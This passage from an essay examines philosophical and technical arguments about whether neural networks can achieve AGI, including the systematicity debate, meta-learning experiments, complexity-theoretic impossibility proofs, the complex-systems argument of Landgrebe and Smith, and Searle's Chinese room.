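
1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but is unable to think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
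3. In a symbol system, the thought is an expression such as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire), which a rule builds from separate symbols. The same rule and symbols also give introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann), so a system that can form one can form the other.
4. In a network whose thoughts have no parts, each thought is a separate item. The network could have the first thought and lack the second.
5. Someone could build a network that does have symbols as parts, and operations that work on them. But that network would merely implement a symbol system, and the symbols would do the explaining.
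6. So networks may describe the hardware that the mind runs on, but they aren't a rival theory of the mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the network in step 4 to a phrase book. A tourist can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Reasoning is systematic too. Anyone who can infer from "John and Mary left" that John left can make the same inference when the sentence lists three people. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are also systematic, so that an animal able to learn "choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle" can also learn the reverse.

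The conclusion is about the human mind, so it is a weaker objection to AGI than it sounds. Step 5 isn't a problem for an engineer, because a network that implements a symbol system is still a network and might still be generally intelligent. Step 4 would be a real problem only if training tends to leave the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it could.

### Why correct behavior isn't enough

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that connectionists could only stipulate that a network behaves systematically, without describing a mechanism that makes it do so. They never denied that a network could behave this way.

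Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language with only four sentences, such as "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bill", "Bill saw Ann" and "Bill saw Bill". A program that stores the four as a list will always be right. But if every speaker turned out to know all four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody knows only three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behavior from systematic representations inside the network, and argues that confusing the two has led to conflicting claims about what networks can do.

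Several philosophers replied that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write the rule so that only Ann can introduce people. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a mind could have thoughts built from parts without being able to rearrange them. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a rule with such a restriction is more complicated than the ordinary one, so a symbol system is systematic by default.

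That is a reasonable answer, but it lowers the standard from a guarantee to simplicity, which a large network may be able to meet. With 1,000 names, there are a billion sentences of the form "X introduced Y to Z". Storing each one separately would use up much of the capacity of even a very large network, which has much else to learn. Reusing the same representation of Ann in every position takes far less capacity. A list is the simplest way to store four sentences, but it is impractical for a billion, so training on enough language should push a network toward thoughts with parts. This would explain why gaps are rare, though it wouldn't rule them out.

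*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of the debate, also describes an objection that David Chalmers raised in 1993. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments against networks apply to all networks, including those that do. If the arguments were sound, a symbol system would stop being systematic when run on a network, which nobody believes.

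### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, agreed that connectionists needed to give an explanation and tried to provide one. The difficulty is representing who did what. One proposal at the time used a unit for each combination of person and role, such as "Ann as introducer" and "Ann as the person introduced". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing connects two such units, so a network might have one without the other.

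In 1990 Smolensky proposed giving Ann the same list of numbers in every role, and then combining it with a second list that stands for the role. A small version works like this:

1. Choose a list for each person: Ann is (2, 1), Bill is (1, 3) and Claire is (3, 2).
2. Choose a list for each role. The introducer is (1, 1, 1, 1), the person introduced is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the person they meet is (1, 1, −1, −1).
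3. Multiply every number in a person's list by every number in the list for that person's role. The result is called a tensor product. For Bill as the person introduced, it has two rows, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (3, −3, 3, −3).
4. Do the same for Ann as introducer and Claire as the person Bill meets, and add the three results. This gives (6, 4, 0, −2) and (6, 0, 2, −4).

Those eight numbers are the activity of eight units, and together they represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Each unit's activity combines contributions from all three people, so no single unit stands for Ann. A fuller version would give the verb a role too.

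The network can still recover the parts. To find out whom Ann introduced, it multiplies each row, entry by entry, by the list for that role, adds up the products and divides by 4. The first row gives (6 − 4 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1 and the second gives (6 − 0 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3, so the answer is (1, 3), or Bill. Ann and Claire cancel out because the role lists are at right angles to one another.

"Bill introduced Claire to Ann" uses the same six lists and is represented as (6, 0, 2, −4) and (6, 2, 4, 0). A network that can combine these people with these roles can represent all six arrangements of the three names, for much the same reason that a symbol system can.

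Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that connectionism is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic networks and unsystematic ones, so Smolensky's design doesn't show that networks in general explain anything. They were right about networks in general, but building AGI takes only one good design. A bigger weakness was that Smolensky chose the scheme himself and didn't show how a network could learn it. Researchers later built tensor products into networks that learn. According to Russin and colleagues, these networks did well at translation and mathematical word problems, but some failed on problems outside their training range.

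Ordinary transformers have no tensor products of this kind, but attention can do a similar job. In an example from Russin and colleagues, a query that in effect represents the role of a verb's object matches the key of the noun in that role, and the noun's value supplies the content. Nobody specifies these roles in advance, so the network must learn useful ones during training.

### Minsky and Marcus on what networks lack

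Marvin Minsky, co-author of *Perceptrons*, thought it was a mistake to choose between symbols and networks. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) called purely connectionist networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". He thought purely symbolic systems were just as deficient at handling the loose, approximate connections that people use to come up with ideas. In his view, this was why robots could assemble intricate machinery in a factory but couldn't help with ordinary housework, where every rule has exceptions.

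His solution was a large system with many kinds of representation, and managers to switch between them when one got stuck. He suggested that a person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" forms a picture of the scene, a sense of the movement, a script for giving, and assumptions about why Mary did it. He blamed both camps for wanting a theory as tidy as physics when the brain is a messy product of evolution.

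Minsky also said that networks lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory, and he was right in one respect. Today's models reason much better when they can write out intermediate steps, which gives them a memory made of words and symbols. They also use ordinary programs to calculate or check proofs. But his word "inherently" was too strong, because a neural network writes the steps and selects which program to call, and nobody programmed a symbolic reasoner into it.

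Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the critics who denied that AGI had arrived, has continued this criticism since the 1990s. In his central example, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, so that when it saw 1010 it had to answer 1010. He trained it only on even numbers. It learned to copy other even numbers, but when he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would answer 1111, because people see the rule "the output is the same as the input" and apply it to any input.

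The network failed because it learned each digit separately. In training, the last digit of every answer was 0, so the last output unit learned to stay off. The last input was also always 0, and the weights from an inactive input don't change. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, placeholders that can stand for anything, like x in algebra. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies seem to have something like them. After hearing two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", the babies listened longer to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the old pattern.

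Marcus has since argued for hybrids that combine networks with explicit symbols. For a while the evidence supported him. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Standard networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample. But when the training data included "jump" only on its own and the test used commands like "jump twice", they got about 1% right in the original study. A hybrid in which a network wrote the rules as a program did almost perfectly.

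However, networks without explicit symbols soon caught up. One design used separate streams for the structure of a command and the meaning of its words, and scored 78%, while a similar one reached 99%. So Marcus was right that standard training often fails to produce rules that apply to any input, but the SCAN results did not support the claim that engineers must build in the symbols by hand.

### Lake and Baroni's experiment

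Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then tried to get systematic behavior from a standard transformer by changing only how they trained it. They tested people and the network on the same made-up language, in which words stand for rows of colored circles:

- "Dax" means red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow.
- "Fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
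- "Blicket" puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

The 25 people in the main analysis had to work out these rules from 14 examples and apply them to 10 new instructions. They had seen "zup" only on its own but now had to use it in combinations. The longer instructions also required applying one rule to the result of another. For instance, the correct answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green.

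The network was trained on 100,000 small languages of this type, each with its own rules and word meanings. For each language, it received the examples and a new instruction as a single input, and training adjusted its weights to improve its answer. This is called meta-learning because the network learns how to pick up a new language from examples. Its weights then stayed fixed during the test on a language it had never seen.

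People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers, and the best of ten training runs got everything right when the network always gave its top answer. The perfect score is better evidence than the close match with people's accuracy, because the researchers had mixed humanlike mistakes into the training at about the rate people made them. On SCAN's "jump" test, the method cut the error rate from 99% to 0.2%.

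Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also reported that their network failed completely on the parts of SCAN and a similar test that required longer outputs or new sentence structures, and they did not expect it to handle tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### The re-test

In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas reported further tests of Lake and Baroni's network. They used the version trained only on correct answers, because it generalized best. They kept the original rules and kinds of example, generated 100 random instructions, and tested each one with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

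The network often got "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" wrong, which should give yellow yellow yellow red yellow red, although it had succeeded with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the right answer to the "zup blicket" instruction is six yellow circles, so a network that got the order wrong would still pass. Other results are harder to excuse. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on the pattern of the "dax blicket" instruction was 62% when the held-out color was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of color shouldn't matter.

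They also replaced the "three" in "repeat three times" with other numbers. During practice, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a color two to eight times, though less reliably toward the top of that range. It couldn't learn to repeat a color nine times, perhaps only because it had never had to produce so many circles. But it also couldn't learn to "repeat" a color once, which just means copying it and is close to the task that Marcus's network failed in the 1990s. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a color four times, even though it had practiced with three and five.

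This is strong evidence that the network had learned a collection of rules close to those it practiced, rather than a general idea of repetition. Its perfect score came from a narrow test. Lake and Baroni's claim to have met the challenge was therefore premature, even if the challenge is only about behavior. Nobody has tested people on the new instructions, so we can't be certain they would do much better on the longest ones, but it's hard to imagine an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

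Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments can't support their further conclusion that current networks with generic designs do not behave systematically. The network has about 1.4 million weights, and GPT-3 has 125,000 times as many. It is limited to eight words and six colors, has no way to take in a new word, and was trained only on this task. One would expect a network trained on numbers only as a handful of separate rules to fail to interpolate between three and five. A large language model's training data includes counting in millions of contexts. The re-test shows that training on one family of puzzles didn't produce a general ability, but it doesn't show what much broader training does.

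### Larger models

Russin and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word is a broad kind of meta-learning. Text often introduces an unfamiliar name or made-up word and then uses it in new combinations, so a model that learns to pick up words from context will predict better. On this view, a model can learn to combine new words systematically without anyone designing exercises to teach this skill.

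The early evidence was mixed. GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's puzzles. A version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a difficult form of SCAN, but 99.7% when researchers showed it how to break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model had the ability, but people had to supply part of the structure. Models that reason at length before answering now supply much of that structure themselves.

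Renaming the parts of a problem is a good test of whether someone has grasped its structure, because the names shouldn't matter to someone who has. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on puzzles about stacking blocks, then on the same puzzles with misleading names for the actions. A large version of Meta's Llama model solved 63% of the original puzzles but only 1% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also dropped sharply, from 98% to 53%, but it did nearly as well on the renamed puzzles as Llama did on the originals.

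Language models also handle facts in their prompt much more systematically than facts they learned in training, which they can end up knowing in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is the kind of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn described. When the first fact was in the prompt, though, models had little trouble reversing it. People have a milder form of the same problem. For example, they find it hard to recite the alphabet backward.

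These models are now old, and their successors have proved major, previously unproven theorems, which requires applying long chains of rules to unfamiliar expressions. It is therefore very hard to argue that networks can't behave systematically in practice. Performance can still depend on the setup, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

Whether the large models contain symbols is a separate question, and answering it requires looking inside them. Russin and colleagues say that the networks people have examined tend to have some features of a symbol system but also differ from one in interesting ways. They reject Fodor and Pylyshyn's assumption that any network that succeeds must be a symbol system underneath. If "symbol system" means anything that behaves systematically, that assumption is true by definition and explains nothing.

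### A harder version of the challenge

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, agrees that the old challenge has lost much of its force and proposes a harder one, which is whether a model's thought as a whole is systematic in the sense used by philosophers such as Kant. A body of thought is systematic in this sense if it is consistent and coherent, covers its subject and rests on few principles. A model can understand every rearrangement of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and still be inconsistent, telling one person that Ann made the introduction and another that she didn't.

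Queloz thinks language models fall short here. A model may sound like a well-read person in one conversation and flatly contradict itself in the next. It may also justify its answers with principles that it drops when they become inconvenient. He finds this unsurprising, because the training text is full of contradictions. Later training favors coherent answers, but it mostly assesses them one at a time. He mentions several possible remedies, including training directly for consistency and having models look up facts in reliable databases.

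How much this matters depends on the job. Queloz points out that not every model needs to be as systematic as possible, and a network that looks for breast cancer in scans can be useful without a unified view of the world. But someone who receives a decision from a court or a hospital ethics committee can check that it was fair only if the same principles apply to similar cases. An AGI would have to make decisions like these and carry out research projects that last for months, so it would need to keep track of its earlier conclusions. This is why GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories was a serious weakness.

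People contradict themselves too, so falling short of Queloz's standard doesn't prove that a machine isn't intelligent. Explicit symbols don't prevent contradictions either. Cyc, a decades-long project to write common sense down as logical rules, divides its knowledge into separate contexts, partly so that contradictory statements can coexist.

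## Arguments that the route is impossible in principle

Most objections to neural networks concern particular designs or training methods, so a better network can overcome them. A sound proof of impossibility would settle the question without anyone having to examine what networks have done so far. One group of critics claims to have proved that no machine can learn to behave like a person in a realistic amount of time. Others hold that minds are too complex for anyone to model. John Searle's argument about simulated brains, often grouped with these, concerns whether a machine would understand anything rather than what it could do.

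### A claimed proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise argument. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a humanlike machine by training it on examples of human behavior. They give her every advantage, including error-free examples and any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet. They also grant that the mind is a kind of computation, so a suitable program must exist.

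The formal version of the problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behavior is a string of some fixed length.
- D is the source of examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains those that a person might display in situation s. A random choice is therefore humanlike with probability |B_s|/|B|.
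- K is the length of the longest program the engineer can store.

The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when s comes from D. The engineer may fail most of the time, as long as the probability of success is at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, provided they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose situations have 100 bits, there are only two behaviors, one of them is right each time, and ε is 1/n². The program then has to be right just 50.01% of the time.

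Even this, they claim, is intractable, which means that the resources any method needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. (Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.)

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each made up of n bits and a one-bit label, and must decide whether some fast program of size at most k gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is promised to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Ciphers give some idea of why. If a good cipher produces the labels, a short program that contains the key predicts them all, but to anyone without the key they look like coin tosses.

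The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the n bits as the situation and the label as the behavior. Set K equal to k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method succeeds only 1% of the time, 500 runs give it a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.
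5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

The method would almost certainly find a program that beats chance when a perfect program exists, and it could not find one when no short program beats chance. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations. They apply this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. When a system seems humanlike, they think it is because nobody has tested it hard enough.

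### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error in step 2. The engineer wanted a method that learns from human behavior. But the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source a computer can sample quickly, and a method that learns very well from people might fail on a cipher. The proof's appendix does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution", but that goal is much more ambitious than the engineer's. The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that can learn everything a short program can do. Computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are unlearnable. According to Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had shown that a general method for learning circuits would break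 cryptography.

The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human. If photographs and their labels replaced situations and behaviors, the same steps would "prove" that no network can learn to classify ImageNet, which AlexNet did well in 2012, and that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The mistake is to assume that every case of a hard general problem is hard. For instance, no known fast method can decide whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution, but the task is easy when the formula is a list of conditions with two variables each. Human behavior is also a special case with a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules, and most sentences are roughly grammatical.

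Language models are a counterexample closer to the theorem's subject. If the situation is several pages of text and the behavior is the next word, a model chooses a word that a person might have written far more often than a random pick from the dictionary would, so it easily meets the theorem's very low standard. Text is only one part of human behavior, but the theorem is supposed to cover language too.

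Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have messier data than the idealized engineer in their theorem, so their task must be even harder. But the idealized engineer has to cope with every possible source of examples, which makes that job harder in this respect, so the theorem sets no minimum difficulty for the real one. The theorem also gives no numbers, and a problem can be intractable as its size grows without limit yet still be manageable at the sizes people care about.

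The proof might be repairable if some human behavior were unlearnable. A person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out a secret key, no machine can predict the encrypted message, but neither can other people, so this failure is weak evidence against the machine's intelligence.

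Any repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn photographs easily partly because their design suits photographs. Children are an even better example, since their evolved biases help them learn to talk and act like the people around them from a limited sample of behavior. The problem is therefore tractable for at least one kind of learner. Guerzhoy acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee engineers will find biases that work as well.

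*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) makes a related argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either people are an exponentially unlikely accident or the assumption about hard problems is false. The argument doesn't defend any particular training method, since evolution took billions of years and didn't learn from examples of human behavior. It does count against the broader claim that making a mind is intractable by any means.

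Nobody seems to have published a reply to the objection. In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The article's main text doesn't discuss the objection. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable.

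Even a repaired proof would not rule out AGI, because the theorem is about resembling people, and a system could do the work required of AGI without resembling them. For example, a network that learns mathematics from a program that checks its answers only has to get the answers right, whether or not it matches any human's behavior.

### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument from their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It goes roughly like this:

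1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model such a system only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce intelligent behavior.

By "complex" they mean more than complicated. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, it exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behavior depends on context, and even the range of states it can be in keeps changing. They are materialists, and they don't think the obstacle is slow hardware. They think nobody can obtain the necessary model. (They also attack the benchmarks that AI companies use, but accept that bad benchmarks wouldn't prove their thesis.)

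#### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The formal part of their case is about ergodicity. Take a system whose state x changes to T(x) at each step, and suppose these steps leave the overall probabilities of its states unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1. In other words, it has no separate regions to get stuck in. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state of an ergodic system,

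[f(x) + f(T(x)) + ... + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x))]/n → E[f]

Here f is any quantity with a finite average, such as speed, and E[f] is its average over all the states, weighted by their probabilities. The average over a long time therefore equals the average over all the states. In a bottle of still water, following one molecule for long enough gives the same average speed as a snapshot of all of them. But a thermometer left in one of two rooms will never show the average temperature of both, however long it stays there.

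Landgrebe and Smith borrow another example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler starts with $100, and each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round (√0.9 is about 0.949). After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while the median gambler has 52 cents. Only about 14% of gamblers are ahead, and a few of them have won enormous amounts.

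Training a neural network reduces its average error on past examples, in the hope that its error on future cases will be similar. The usual mathematical guarantees require the past and future cases to come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their environment are non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data, and a low error in training does not guarantee a low error on future cases.

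The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because it's easy to model. Simple arithmetic gives the average, the median and the share of gamblers who are ahead. Anyone who watched enough rounds could also learn the two multipliers and the odds, which stay fixed even though the gambler's wealth never settles down. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. But if a non-ergodic process can be this easy to model, non-ergodicity can't be the whole reason minds are hard to model, and the real difficulty would be that the rules themselves change.

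Changing rules are a problem for networks, but the lack of a guarantee that a network will still work after a change doesn't mean it will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, with no guarantee that what they learned will still apply. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a brain can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, but they don't show that only a brain could have it.

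#### What a network can approximate

Supporters of neural networks sometimes answer with the universal approximation theorem, the 1989 result about networks with one hidden layer. Its later, more general form goes like this. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any margin of error, however small. Then some network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

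stays within that margin of f over the whole set. A and C contain the weights going into and out of the hidden units, b contains the units' thresholds with their signs reversed, and σ is the function that each unit applies to its total. Any continuous σ will do unless it is a polynomial. If σ were a polynomial of degree 3, the network's output would also be a polynomial of degree 3 at most, no matter how many units it had.

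With a single input, it's easy to see why the theorem is true. A hidden unit with the usual S-shaped curve and a very large weight acts almost like a step, jumping from 0 to 1 at one point. Adding steps of different heights makes a staircase, and about 100 steps can keep it within 0.01 of the curve x² between 0 and 1. With ten inputs, each cut into 100 intervals, the same approach would divide the space into 10²⁰ cells. So a network that is "large enough" may be far too large to build, although cleverer constructions need fewer units for many functions.

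Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits:

- The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. This is the most important limit, and they are right about it. Guerzhoy makes a similar point from the other side. He finds that many skeptical arguments about language models, including some that seem to be about what networks can represent, are really about what they can learn. Experiments are a better guide to that than this theorem.

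- The theorem covers a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas nature is open and changing. The bound is less of a restriction than it sounds. According to Fortnow, leading language models take in about a million words and pieces of words at most, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though enormous. Human senses have limits too.

- The theorem requires a stable relationship between inputs and outputs. People don't provide one if the input is just a question, since the same person may answer it differently tomorrow. But the input can include the whole conversation so far, and the output can be a set of probabilities instead of one answer.

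Fortnow argues that trained models cope with complexity by using probabilities, treating what they can't predict as chance. He proves this for pseudorandom generators, programs whose output no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a model that can compute its probabilities quickly fits such output at least as well as pure chance does, its predictions must be very close to pure chance. The model ends up with sensible odds without discovering the hidden rule. Landgrebe and Smith could object that in human affairs the odds change too. That change is a good reason to expect errors and to keep retraining models, but it doesn't prove that the errors will always be too large.

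#### The answer from physics

A different answer to Landgrebe and Smith starts from the quantum version of the physical Church-Turing thesis that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. If a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, it can in principle simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They also point out that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, but this matters only if a simulation has to begin with particles, and emulation researchers hope that a much coarser level will be enough. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either, so a simulation that did what one person might have done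 would be as intelligent as that person.

### Whether AGI needs a model of a whole person

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It might mean that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system, or that no method for doing so could ever exist. The book's evidence is about current methods, but its conclusion depends on the second meaning.

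Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as the kind of impossibility they have in mind, but Rapaport points out that they derive no contradiction from the idea of modeling a mind. Landgrebe and Smith rely partly on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who, they say, ruled out the revolution in mathematics that modeling a mind would require. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

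The 2026 paper doesn't mention this reply and still uses both meanings. It begins by calling AGI "mathematically impossible" but later refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The second claim is much weaker, and obtaining a good enough model would refute it.

Rapaport also disputes how good the model must be. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Rapaport argues that every model has to leave things out, and that this makes models usable. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of the gas would be worse off than one who knew only its temperature and pressure. People act on incomplete models of the world, so an AGI should be able to as well.

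Landgrebe and Smith also insist in their book that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Without this premise, the difficulty of modeling a brain would be no evidence against machines that work in some other way. In the new paper they support the premise by noting that drugs that disturb only part of the brain's activity can badly impair the mind. This shows that a brain needs its parts to work properly, but not that a machine needs the same parts. An electric car, for example, runs without the fuel pump that a gasoline car needs.

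Language models are trained on text, without being given a model of the human organism. The book described mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT appeared the year the book was published. Rapaport wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, although he doubted that it understood what it was saying. One could object that chatbots still make mistakes and so can't respond appropriately throughout any conversation, but people misunderstand each other too.

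Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Networks have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs can't have been in the training text. This weakens their position only somewhat, because they accept that computers can handle systems with strict rules, and mathematics is one. But it does mean that machines that model no organism could do a large part of intellectual work. Their argument is stronger where the rules are loose and the situation keeps changing, as in running a business or looking after a patient. People can test how well networks do such work.

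The argument threatens brain emulation more, because emulation does need a model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would fail if brains were like turbulent water. But a copy that drifts away from the original may still work. Weather models diverge from the actual weather after a couple of weeks but still produce realistic weather. Nobody knows whether a simplified brain would drift as harmlessly or break down. Finding out will require experiments on small animals, since the definition of a complex system doesn't settle the question.

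Rapaport doubts that neural networks will reach AGI without explicit symbolic methods for things like common sense. He wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and networks have improved a lot since, but his reply was meant to show only that AGI is possible, whether or not neural networks can achieve it.

### Searle's simulated brain

In his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program, however good its answers, isn't enough for understanding.

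One response to Searle's Chinese room argument, which he called the brain simulator reply, was that he had picked the wrong program. On this view, a program that imitated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand Chinese if the speaker does.

Searle answered by replacing the rulebook with a system of water pipes. Each valve corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the man in the room opens and closes valves according to instructions. Once the right valves have opened, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the system copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He regarded the brain as a machine and accepted that people might one day build another machine that thinks, as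 long as it had the brain's causal powers and didn't merely run a program.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't limit what a simulated brain could do. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the room could answer any question in Chinese that an expert could, it could also review a contract or suggest an experiment, whether or not anything inside it understood. So someone can accept Searle's argument and still expect emulation or neural networks to produce AGI. The argument is an objection only if AGI is defined to require real understanding as well as the ability to do the work.

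Performance tests therefore cannot settle whether Searle was right. He imagined a machine that passes every test, so a pass would not refute him, and a failure would be evidence of a bad program rather than of missing causal powers.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right about understanding. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize all the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Zenon Pylyshyn, later Fodor's co-author, raised a more troubling case. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that had exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person would keep talking as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it, and no one could tell.

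The storm comparison is also weaker than it looks. Rapaport argues that an emulation of a process can be the real thing when the process consists of handling information. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm is not wet. Understanding might be like wetness or like addition, and the water-pipe example doesn't show which. Intellectual work is much more clearly like addition, because it produces things such as proofs, designs and diagnoses. If a simulated mathematician wrote a valid proof, it would be just as valid as a living mathematician's. Whether the simulated mathematician understood the proof, or had any experiences at all, would still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat the simulated mathematician.

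## What neural networks could do by the end of 2026 and how critics read it

In early 2025 many AI researchers doubted that making neural networks larger would lead to AGI. By the end of 2026, a mathematician working with a network had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Few of the doubters had named mathematics as what networks lacked, so the proof may not refute most of them.

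### What the doubters said was missing

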